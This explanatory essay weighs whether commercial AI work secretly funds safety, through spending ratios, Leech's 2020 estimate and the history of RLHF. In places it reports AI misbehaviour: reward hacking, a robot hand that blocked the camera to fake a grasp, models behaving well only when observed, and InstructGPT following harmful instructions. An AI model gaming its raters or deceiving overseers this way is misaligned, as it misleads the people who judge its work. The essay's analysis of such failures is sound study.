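# Safety spillovers from commercial AI development and the neglectedness of AI safety

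## What the spending ratio counts and what it leaves out

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. It includes technical research, much of it on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), and policy work on how companies and governments should handle the technology. Capabilities work is the research, engineering and computing power that enable AI systems to do more. The world spends many times as much on capabilities as on safety, and people who want more safety work often cite that gap as a reason to fund it or make a career of it. They call AI safety neglected, meaning that few resources go to it, and they take this as a sign that extra resources would achieve a lot.

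One objection is that the gap between capabilities spending and safety spending is misleading. Companies that sell AI have their own reasons to make it dependable, since customers will not keep paying for an assistant that ignores instructions or a coding tool that wipes a database. Better models may also help safety researchers do their work. Some commercial spending therefore lowers AI risk as a by-product (a safety spillover), and counting every commercial dollar as capabilities spending leaves out this contribution. Critics reply that market pressure leads companies to fix the failures customers notice and neglect the catastrophic ones. Both sides could be partly right, but nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine how far each is right.

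### Why a small budget might mean a high return

The case for working on neglected problems rests on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so newcomers are left with worse ones. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which works extremely well. Governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is unlikely to find a top opportunity there.

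80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already being spent. If two problems are equally large and tractable, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $1 billion, an extra dollar does ten times as much good when spent on the first.

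The organisation builds this into a formula with three factors:

good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. When they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good that one more person or dollar would do.

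*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, disputes how widely the assumption of diminishing returns holds. Some problems yield almost all their benefit only when the work is finished, just as a vaccine protects nobody while it is half-developed. If solving such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, an hour spent late, when many people are working on it, is worth as much as an hour spent early, when few are. The essay suggests that getting an AI's goals right may be a problem of this kind, if any deviation from perfect programming could still end in disaster. It adds that early groundwork can raise later returns, because someone has to find out which opportunities are good.

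These points are fair, but they do not make the hidden-budget objection succeed. When a partial solution to a problem has no value, commercial work counts only if it supplies pieces that the complete solution needs. A large volume of work on nearby problems could therefore count for nothing.

80,000 Hours cautions that neglect is a good sign only when other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. For example, few institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is a legitimate reason to avoid it. One suspected bad reason for neglecting AI safety is that the people who would benefit (the general public and future generations) are not the people who pay for AI.

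All of this concerns absolute neglectedness, the amount that goes to safety. Relative neglectedness is the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending, and the formula does not include it. Doubling capabilities spending would not make the easy discoveries in safety research any harder to make.

The ratio matters because safety researchers need answers before dangerous systems exist. Capabilities spending helps determine when that will be, and each stronger generation of models brings new failures to understand. The ratio is the better measure if safety has to keep pace with capabilities, while the total is better if safety is a research problem of fixed size. People often conflate the two, usually by citing the ratio, which is more dramatic, to support a claim about marginal returns.

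### The figures in 2026

The best-known version of the ratio, from 2023, is based on headcount. It compares about 300 alignment researchers with some 100,000 capabilities researchers, or roughly 300 to 1. The larger number was a guess extrapolated from the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021, and both researcher counts are now out of date.

Safety funding has grown very fast since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and August alone accounted for $352 million.

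For the wider field there is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of thirteen funders by a platform for charitable grants. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Those sums need handling with some care:

- Some money appears twice, because funders give through one another. Manifund thinks this does not change the big picture.
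- The second-largest entry for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate. At the start of November the foundation had published no list of the grants behind it, and its programme also covers biological defence and AI's effects on young people.
- Commitments are not the same as a year's spending. Coefficient Giving counts a $68 million award to the research group Epoch AI that runs over three years.
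- Definitions move even the best-documented number. Manifund credits the largest funder with $409 million for 2025, where the funder's own count is $351 million, because the bulletin adds up two whole grant funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

The list also omits two big items, the safety teams inside AI companies and the government institutes. The total also excludes Nvidia's promise of computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

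Headcounts are less reliable than budgets. A tally from the autumn of 2025, compiled organisation by organisation, found about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. People in the field objected that some of its figures were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said his group had about 18 technical staff, while the tally listed 10. Someone at a Cambridge research centre, listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. The tally also left out academics who work on safety without calling it that, and many Chinese groups.

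There is one outside estimate of safety staffing at the companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give staffing numbers to the columnist Parmy Olson, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search job profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. Three of the companies still called the estimate too low but again declined to supply a better one, and xAI did not respond.

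Estimates of Anthropic's safety staff depend heavily on who is counting. The 2025 tally gave the company 40 technical safety staff, while Glass.ai found 119. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure "materially understates" the number because safety work runs through all its key teams. This reply is close to the hidden-budget claim, since a headcount of safety specialists will miss most safety work if safety is part of everybody's job, but a company with few specialists would say the same thing.

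Computing power may be a better measure than people, since it is the scarce input to modern AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. If everything else counts as capabilities work, the ratio of capabilities to safety in Anthropic's research is about 16 to 1. This figure covers one week at one company, which classified the work itself. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so there is little reason to assume that its competitors devote a larger share to it.

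The capabilities figure is the weakest. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki article, compares safety spending of $700 million to $1.25 billion a year with capabilities investment of more than $100 billion. It estimates a ratio between 100 to 1 and 150 to 1, but warns that the result depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. The $100 billion is a minimum, and the true total could be several times higher, depending on whether one counts the construction of data centres that will mostly serve paying customers. Dividing that minimum by the charitable money expected for 2026 gives about 54 to 1, but this apparently rapid progress may only reflect the comparison of a newer safety figure with an older capabilities figure. A ratio of around 100 to 1 is good enough as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but not for an argument that depends on whether the true ratio is 50 to 1 or 500 to 1.

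### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours distinguished early on between direct effort, by people deliberately trying to solve a problem, and indirect effort, which people make for other reasons but which also helps. In its example, very little money goes to research aimed at the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is very large, and much of it answers related questions or develops methods that ageing researchers can use. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing has probably come from this indirect work. Counting only the budgets of anti-ageing institutes would therefore greatly understate the effort that contributes to solving the problem.

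The organisation usually leaves indirect effort out of its measure of neglectedness, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by its usefulness. It counts only direct effort there and corrects for the rest under solvability, where the assessor estimates what share of the remaining problem a doubling of direct effort would solve. If commercial work already addresses much of the problem, that share is smaller, because other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches.

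80,000 Hours also accepts the alternative method, which is to count a weighted total of direct and indirect effort and ask what doubling that total would achieve. Either method should give roughly the same answer, but mixing them discounts the value of extra work twice for the same indirect effort. Someone makes this mistake if they argue both that AI safety is less neglected than it looks, because companies do so much of it, and that extra safety researchers would solve less, because companies have already tried the obvious things.

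In practice, people may more often make the opposite mistake and omit the correction altogether. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires predicting the future, and people who quote a spending ratio in conversation rarely get as far as scoring it.

Whichever method one uses, scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem, and this rule is easy to break with AI. Advocates attribute the scale of the problem to the possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If an assessor then counts work to stop chatbots from inventing legal citations as effort on that problem, they are combining the scale of one problem with the neglectedness of another. The citation work may still help against the larger danger, but someone has to argue for the connection.

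### The hidden budget as a formula

The claim becomes easier to test in symbols. Let D be direct safety effort, K commercial effort, and r the relevance rate, meaning the safety value of a unit of commercial work as a fraction of the value of a unit of direct safety work. Effective effort E is then

E = D + rK

and the hidden safety budget is the term rK. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a small extra unit of direct effort is proportional to 1/E. The table takes D = 1 and K = 100. The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic and because 100 to 1 is near the ratios people quote.

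| Relevance rate r | Hidden budget rK | Effective effort E | Value of an extra direct unit, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 9% |

At a relevance rate of 1%, commercial work doubles the effective effort and halves the value of an additional safety researcher. At 0.1%, it changes each quantity by about a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in the spending figures. The dispute therefore depends on whether the rate is closer to 1% or 0.1%, and intuition is little help with numbers that small. A 2020 estimate of safety work done for other reasons was an attempt to determine the rate.

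The formula also shows how much double counting changes the result. With r at 1%, an extra unit of direct effort is worth half as much as the naive ratio implies. Someone who divides by effective effort under neglectedness and then also halves solvability would wrongly conclude that it is worth a quarter as much.

The hidden budget equals the direct budget when r = D/K, so the more lopsided the spending, the lower the relevance rate at which the two are equal. That rate is 1% at 100 to 1, a third of 1% at the 300 to 1 of 2023, and about 6% at the 16 to 1 inside Anthropic's research. An advocate who tries to show how neglected safety is by picking the most extreme ratio available also lowers the relevance rate an objector has to establish.

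The formula simplifies in ways that favour the objection. It treats r as one number, but commercial work may be highly relevant to one kind of failure and irrelevant to another, which is the reason to break effort down by failure before drawing conclusions. It also ignores that the same K that pays for reliability engineering brings dangerous systems closer. A full account would subtract that harm from the value of the spillovers, and for some commercial work the net relevance rate could be negative.

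It also assumes that commercial work substitutes for direct work, which is not always true. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, a defender of the 80,000 Hours framework suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. On that measure, more money in a field raises the value of another person in it. AI tools might affect safety research in a similar way. Suppose better models double what every safety researcher gets done. Effective effort is then 2D, and the field makes more progress. But under logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher stays the same because the newcomer gets the tools too, so the field is no less neglected at the margin.

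### How commercial work could make AI safer

People who think a large amount of safety spending goes uncounted propose three ways that commercial money reaches safety. The first is demand for reliable products. Buyers want systems that follow instructions, tell the truth and stop when told to, so a company that wants their business has to work on production alignment, which means making the models now on sale behave well.

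Commercial AI development also contributes to safety through the robustness work that any serious software industry does, such as security, monitoring, data protection, cleaning datasets, and testing against hostile inputs. Most of this work appears in company accounts as ordinary engineering, so an outsider adding up capabilities spending would include it.

The last is the use of better models as research tools. A model sold as a coding assistant can also write the code for a safety experiment, and researchers can experiment on the model itself, which is more realistic than the toy systems of ten years ago. These benefits don't require the developer to care about safety.

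Each route is plausible and each has limits, and the limits differ from case to case. Four questions help to sort the cases.

Sellers have a commercial reason to fix failures that hurt their customers, such as an AI assistant booking the wrong flight. They have less reason to prevent harm to third parties, because that harm doesn't stop the sale. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and markets typically supply too little protection against it. For example, a model that helps a customer make a pathogen may do what the customer wanted while putting other people at risk.

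Companies fix failures that show up early in complaints, test results and cancelled subscriptions. A fault that appears once in ten million uses, or only when a model is powerful enough to do real damage, produces none of those signals in time. The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it is being observed, since testing then gives false reassurance.

The standard method for making today's AI assistants behave well is to train them on human ratings of their answers. This works fairly well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody can rate a hundred thousand lines of unfamiliar code at a glance. If AI systems' work becomes too complex for people to judge, the money spent on perfecting this method will have made today's systems safer but may do little for later ones.

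The classification also depends on whether the work would have happened without safety-motivated people or rules. Much of what looks like commercial safety work comes from employees who joined a company because they worried about AI risk, or from a legal duty that campaigners fought for. That work belongs under D, even when a product team's budget pays for it. Counting it under K makes the market look more protective than it is, and the mistake would become apparent only after those employees had left or the rule had lapsed.

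## A 2020 estimate of safety work done for other reasons

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) is probably the fullest attempt to quantify indirect effort. It appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' time and money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave it fourth place in the forum's prize for that July. The judge liked the reasoning but was unsure what to make of the conclusions. Leech was a PhD student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest, since he was arguing that universities matter.

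Leech started from the kind of figures that had convinced him AI safety was the best thing to work on. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe. A 2018 tally by Seb Farquhar came to $9.09 million but, according to a footnote, left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. Leech came to believe that such figures were too low because they left out these people.

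In Leech's estimate, direct effort (D) is the work of the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, specialist institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and Leech counted that third only as direct effort to avoid double counting. He asked how much the rest of academic AI adds.

### From ordinary research to long-term safety

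Leech defines AI safety as anything that helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Few academics work on controlling AGI, so he relies on two overlaps to connect the work most academics do with that problem.

It is easy to accept that work on capabilities and work on short-term safety overlap. A system that can break when its input is slightly noisy is less useful and less safe, so robustness research serves both purposes. Leech's clearest example is transparency research, which tries to show what a trained system has learned and what it is aiming at. This research was fashionable in universities, and 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in researcher Evan Hubinger's survey relied on it.

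The overlap between short-term and long-term safety is more controversial. Leech assumes only that some work on current systems will transfer to AGI. He also offers a weaker version, in which the work helps in some way other than technical transfer. It might give researchers AI tools for alignment, bring people into the field, or persuade doubters that the problem exists. He had found one list useful for persuading doubters, a collection of cases in which AI systems satisfied their objective as written but not as intended.

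The estimate has to specify what share of current work will help. Hardly anyone would deny that some of it will, but "some" could mean one paper in a thousand or one in three, and those shares imply very different hidden budgets.

### The formula

Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. To find the part of their work that bears on long-term safety, he used this filter:

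SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The symbols are all shares between 0 and 1:

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety.
- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share of AI work that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

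The term C × CS × SL covers capabilities researchers whose work happens to make current systems safer, which in turn helps with later ones. The term S × SL covers people who already work on the safety of current systems. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives a number of people.

SL appears in both products, so it factors out:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

The result is therefore directly proportional to SL. If SL is ten times too high, the final headcount is too. The bracket cannot exceed 1, while a very low SL can bring the headcount close to zero. People disagree about SL more than about any other input.

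The round numbers in this example are illustrative, not Leech's. With 90,000 academics, C at 80%, CS at 10%, S at 5% and SL at 10%, the bracket is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and SR is 1.3%, which gives 1,170 relevant people. Of these, 720 come from capabilities research and 450 from short-term safety.

Leech then applied an 80% discount, assuming that adjacent academic work achieves a fifth as much per unit as work aimed explicitly at AGI. This reduces 1,170 people to the equivalent of 234 dedicated safety researchers. With SL at 1% instead of 10%, the same steps give 23.

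Whether 234 is a lot depends on the size of the direct effort, for which Leech had several overlapping lists. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a specialist discussion site, since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. A third-party database listed 778 names, many of them inactive or working on other risks. The table uses 110 for D and keeps the other illustrative inputs fixed. Its last column again assumes logarithmic returns.

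| SL | Relevant academics | Equivalent after the 80% discount | Hidden budget ÷ direct effort | Value of an extra direct researcher, compared with no hidden budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,170 | 234 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 5% | 585 | 117 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 2% | 234 | 47 | 0.4 | 70% |
| 1% | 117 | 23 | 0.2 | 82% |

The hidden budget exceeds the direct one when SL is above about 4.7%. At an SL of 10%, the relevance rate r is 0.2 × 1.3%, or 0.26%. A rate of 0.12% was enough for AI academics to match safety researchers in 2020, because on this count there were some 800 academics for every safety researcher.

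### How much weight the estimate can bear

Several of Leech's choices lower his estimate. He left out industry, every academic field other than computer science, and the best-known university safety centres. He also ignored that universities have many more senior researchers who can train juniors, that they have access to government-scale funding, and that the average academic can influence policy and hundreds of students. He deliberately made the 80% discount severe, as a concession to readers who distrusted academia for its paperwork, conformity and pressure to publish quickly.

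Leech wrote that the spread was too wide for anyone to rely on the averages, and that he was confident of a notable contribution but not of any particular figure. He also pointed out that his lower bound stayed above zero even with conservative inputs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because multiplying positive guesses always gives a positive number. Only an SL of zero would bring the estimate to zero, and Leech accepted that SL could be close to that. If short-term and long-term safety are separate classes of problem, and work on one has negligible effect on the other, a smooth discount is inappropriate and the relevance is near zero.

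The discount and SL are also easy to confuse. SL should be the share of short-term work that helps at all, and the discount should be how much less that work helps than dedicated work. Someone who sets SL at 1% because most short-term work helps only slightly, and then takes off 80% for the same reason, has counted the same weakness twice. Leech did not fully separate the two himself. He used the overlap shares to account for the difference between trying to solve a problem and finding a solution by accident, though he suspected they might not be suited to this.

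He raised this doubt while discussing how often scientists solve a problem inadvertently, a question he thought deserved its own post. He suggested that average academic work might compare with work aimed at the problem roughly as the average charity compares with the best ones, in which case aiming at the problem is most of what matters.

### The case for a larger discount

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that he put about 30% weight on Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the penalty should be larger. He said alignment probably requires focused attention, and people trying to do something else will not help much with some of the core problems. He suggested working backwards from each side's total contribution, and guessed that the dedicated groups had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

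If direct effort is 70% of effective effort, as that guess implies, the hidden budget is three-sevenths of D, or about 47 people when D is 110. Reducing 1,170 relevant academics to 47 takes a discount of 96% instead of 80%. Lowering SL to 2% and keeping the discount at 80% gives the same result. Either way, even a critic who thought the estimate too high allowed for a hidden budget that makes an extra direct researcher worth 70% of what the naive ratio implies.

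Shlegeris also found a weakness in how Leech checked his own model. If academics contribute about as much as the dedicated groups, their work should include plenty of results that matter for alignment. Leech listed some, including AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. But Leech also wrote that two pieces of work from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone seemed more significant than anything on the list. Shlegeris said that this did not fit the claim about relative productivity, since the list had only nine academic contributions from two decades.

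Leech replied that he had happened across the nine examples, and that if even he could come up with nine, there were probably many more. That is reasonable, but a longer list of minor results would not answer an objection about value. He conceded that value weights were clearly better than headcounts, which he had used because they were easier to get. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of alignment contributions that could supply the weights.

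They also disagreed about supervision. Leech counted the supply of senior academics as a strength of universities, but Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. Leech suggested that their disagreement might depend on how well general research skill transfers to alignment, and said he had tacitly assumed medium to high transfer.

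Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of the risk it might reduce. He thought the loss could be as little as 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Applying those figures instead of Leech's discount reduces the 1,170 academics to 1,053 or 23. Vojta did not conclude that safety researchers should ignore academia. If the loss is large, telling academics about the risk could make their existing work far more valuable.

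Another suggestion was that the discount should rise over time, because as a field grows and branches out, work on problems outside its main focus becomes a smaller share of the total. On this view, early AI research produced many of alignment's basic tools, but each additional thousand academics will add less unless alignment becomes a main focus of the field. The formula averages over all 90,000 people, so it may overstate what the next academic adds.

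### Counting the harm as well

In a different reply, a commenter accepted that much research affects both safety and capabilities, and asked which it advances more. He thought almost all work by the dedicated groups favours safety on balance, while most mainstream AI research is neutral or favours capabilities. He asked for counterexamples to both claims.

The formula cannot reflect this objection because it can only give capabilities work zero or positive credit. If the capabilities route were dropped, the 450 people from short-term safety would remain, equivalent to 90 after the discount. That is still close to the 110 dedicated researchers.

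Subtracting the harm done by capabilities work weakens the estimate more. If each of the 72,000 academics working on capabilities in the example does harm equal to a third of one per cent of the good a dedicated safety researcher does, the total cancels the whole academic contribution, which is equivalent to 234 dedicated researchers. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so both the sign and the size of the academic contribution are uncertain. This problem doesn't arise if faster AI progress does no harm, but people who cite the spending ratio usually think it does.

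The same commenter picked out formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A count of safety-relevant academics would include people who apply these methods to neural networks. But he wrote that nobody has a specification for recognising kittens, let alone for not manipulating people. When another reader asked why universities such as Stanford were combining formal methods with AI safety, he clarified that he meant the methods were not useful *yet*. Dedicated safety researchers would first have to work out what to specify. If he is right, SL for this subfield is near zero today but could rise later, depending on direct effort.

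### The missing industry

Leech left industry out partly because he needed only a lower bound, and partly because it seemed to publish little research. The AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, suggested that industry published about 10% as many AI papers as academia. Adding those papers to the model would hardly change the estimate.

A practitioner who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics thought this missed most of the relevant work. His team was working on robustness. A model that performs well on the images it was trained on may fail on those from a different clinic, so the team had to build more models to catch anomalies and check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation. He argued that every major company trying to deploy machine learning had similar problems and an enormous commercial incentive to fix them. He also expected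 Google and Microsoft, after some public embarrassments, to put a lot of effort into stopping their language models from producing racist text and misinformation. He therefore concluded that much of the alignment research then attracting charitable money was not very neglected.

Leech agreed that industry was more significant than his model allowed, and asked for any information about the size and quality of unpublished industry work. He also relayed an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that developers cannot sell a useful household robot until they can give it the right goals. Papers are a poor measure of this kind of work, since a hospital team that builds an image checker has little reason to publish a paper about it.

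People who believe in a large hidden budget often find the radiology comment useful, but it also contains evidence against one. The practitioner said that more than 90% of current research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work internally, and no relevance to existential safety. He said most of it aimed to increase users' trust, often with attractive pictures, and seldom tested whether that trust was warranted. He cited studies showing that popular explanation methods did not reveal a model's mechanism and gave people little help in predicting its behaviour.

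This is effectively an estimate of SL for one subfield, and it is below 10%. It comes from somebody sympathetic to the idea of commercial spillovers and concerns transparency, which Leech considered the most obvious case of overlap. Leech replied that he tended to ignore such research himself. If SL is below 10% in the most promising area, then 10% seems high as an average for the whole field. One practitioner's impression is weak evidence, but the evidence for the other inputs is little better.

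### Leech's conclusion and his forecast

Leech asked whether his estimate should change the priority people give to AI safety, and answered "Probably not". He argued that even if the field was bigger than people thought, it was still extremely small next to the investment in capabilities, and highly neglected relative to its importance. He wanted to correct readers' picture of the field and point them to useful work elsewhere, but worried that declaring victory too early would discourage investment. Another commenter accepted that safety was less neglected than it looked but doubted that this mattered, because most problems receive some indirect help, as Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had noted in the thread.

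In a later comment, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair if the argument is that indirect effort is greater than zero and advocates should stop leaving it out. The stronger claim, that academics contribute about as much as the dedicated groups, depends on those numbers.

He also thought academia might eventually do far more safety work than the dedicated groups, because junior academics were becoming more receptive to alignment and prominent researchers were endorsing it. He considered this forecast more important than the estimate for 2020. One person who replied agreed that outsiders would do a great deal of safety work, but thought it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would.

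So far, the reply looks closer to the truth about where safety work happens. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and better-resourced non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which university departments cannot afford. Many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Leech was right about the interest in safety, though. An academic who studies the inner workings of models told Transformer that safety had become a very hot topic among computer science students.

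The hidden budget is harder to see now that work has moved into companies. Transformer reports that from around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A safety result that a company doesn't publish may still make its own products safer, but researchers elsewhere can't learn from it.

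### Inputs that could be measured better today

The size of the direct effort is the easiest input to update. The 2025 tally of safety staff comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and, despite its gaps, is more reliable than Leech's overlapping lists. Setting D at the tally's 600 technical staff while leaving the academic contribution at 234 would raise the value of an extra direct researcher from 32% to 72% of the naive figure. The number of AI academics has surely grown since 2020 as well, so this comparison overstates the increase.

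Researchers could also estimate field size by counting distinct authors instead of relying on a rough extrapolation, since most AI papers appear as preprints under a small number of subject headings. They could estimate C and S from the same papers by having a language model sort the abstracts and then checking a sample by hand. For industry, companies could publish how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic has done for one week of its research. Estimating CS takes more judgement, but a panel could review a few hundred capabilities papers and decide which of them made any current system safer.

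SL is harder to estimate. One approach is to trace the methods that dedicated safety teams now use and count how many came from people who were not trying to improve safety, which would be a systematic version of Leech's nine examples. Another is to let SL vary by subfield, using ratings such as those in Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which assesses how much each area might help to reduce the risk. Tracing methods would show what has helped researchers understand the models built so far. SL also covers systems that do not exist yet, so part of the estimate will still depend on judging how closely they will resemble today's.

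## Assistants that follow instructions and flatter their users

The household robot that Leech mentioned comes from Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described it in a podcast interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Suppose a company wants a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner. It might use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. An engineer might write the scoring rule by hand. If the rule counts only dust, the robot may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a sofa cushion to get the dust inside. The engineer can add a rule about cushions, but any short piece of code will leave out most of what people care about in their homes.

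Nobody would buy this robot. Garfinkel argues that the company can't sell anything until it finds a better way to give the robot the right goals, so alignment is a bottleneck on making AI useful. If many products are like this, companies have a huge financial incentive to do some alignment work, and their systems stay off the market until they have done it.

A company only has to solve as much of the alignment problem as its current product requires. A cleaning robot has to leave the furniture alone, but it doesn't need goals that would stay safe in a machine able to deceive its owner or break into a bank's computers. Weak systems may therefore get alignment that would be inadequate for more capable ones. Solving the problems that hold back a product also brings in revenue, which the company can spend on a more capable system that needs a kind of alignment nobody has worked out.

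The argument also assumes that whoever pays for the product suffers when its goals are wrong. That is true when the product tears its buyer's cushion. It is less true of software that recommends videos or trades shares, because the company using it may earn more by overriding the preferences of viewers or other investors.

### How human comparisons train an assistant

Chatbots put Garfinkel's argument to a test on a large scale. A language model fresh from its initial training can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because both patterns are common on the internet. A good answer is as hard to define in code as a clean house, but people can usually recognise one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this:

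1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank the answers from best to worst.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict these rankings. It reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score.
4. The assistant answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

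The third step needs a way to turn rankings into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made as closely as possible.

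In the fourth step, the developer usually maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters. Without it, an assistant may drift into strange text that scores highly and that no person would like, which is a form of reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task).

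RLHF avoids the problem with hand-written rules, because raters can penalise a ripped cushion that no engineer thought of. But the reward model learns what raters approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. The method's inventors saw this almost immediately, when a simulated robot hand they were training to grasp objects learned to put itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the rater to be holding it.

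### Who deserves the credit

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and chose the one that looked closer to the intended behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano and Amodei worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and Leike did so at DeepMind. They wanted a way to give systems goals too complicated for anyone to write down.

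Customers can't have prompted this work, because OpenAI was a non-profit with no product and no customers. Open Philanthropy, which was funding it partly out of concern about AI risk, had granted it $30 million three months earlier.

The commercial value became clear five years later. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They used about 40 contractors and many requests from OpenAI's own customers. Their main results were:

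- Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the figure was 71%.
- Raters also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion.
- On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often, 21% of the time against 41%.
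- It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

The last result is unsurprising for a system that had become better at following instructions. The contractors who ranked the training answers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The paper listed the models' tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps their greatest limitation. So the method fixed the failures that annoyed customers but, without further work, made one kind of harm to third parties easier to cause.

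OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method and released it in November 2022. Other companies followed, and Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. By a keyword count, preprints about RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then most people in the industry considered RLHF an ordinary stage of building a chatbot, and few would have called it safety work.

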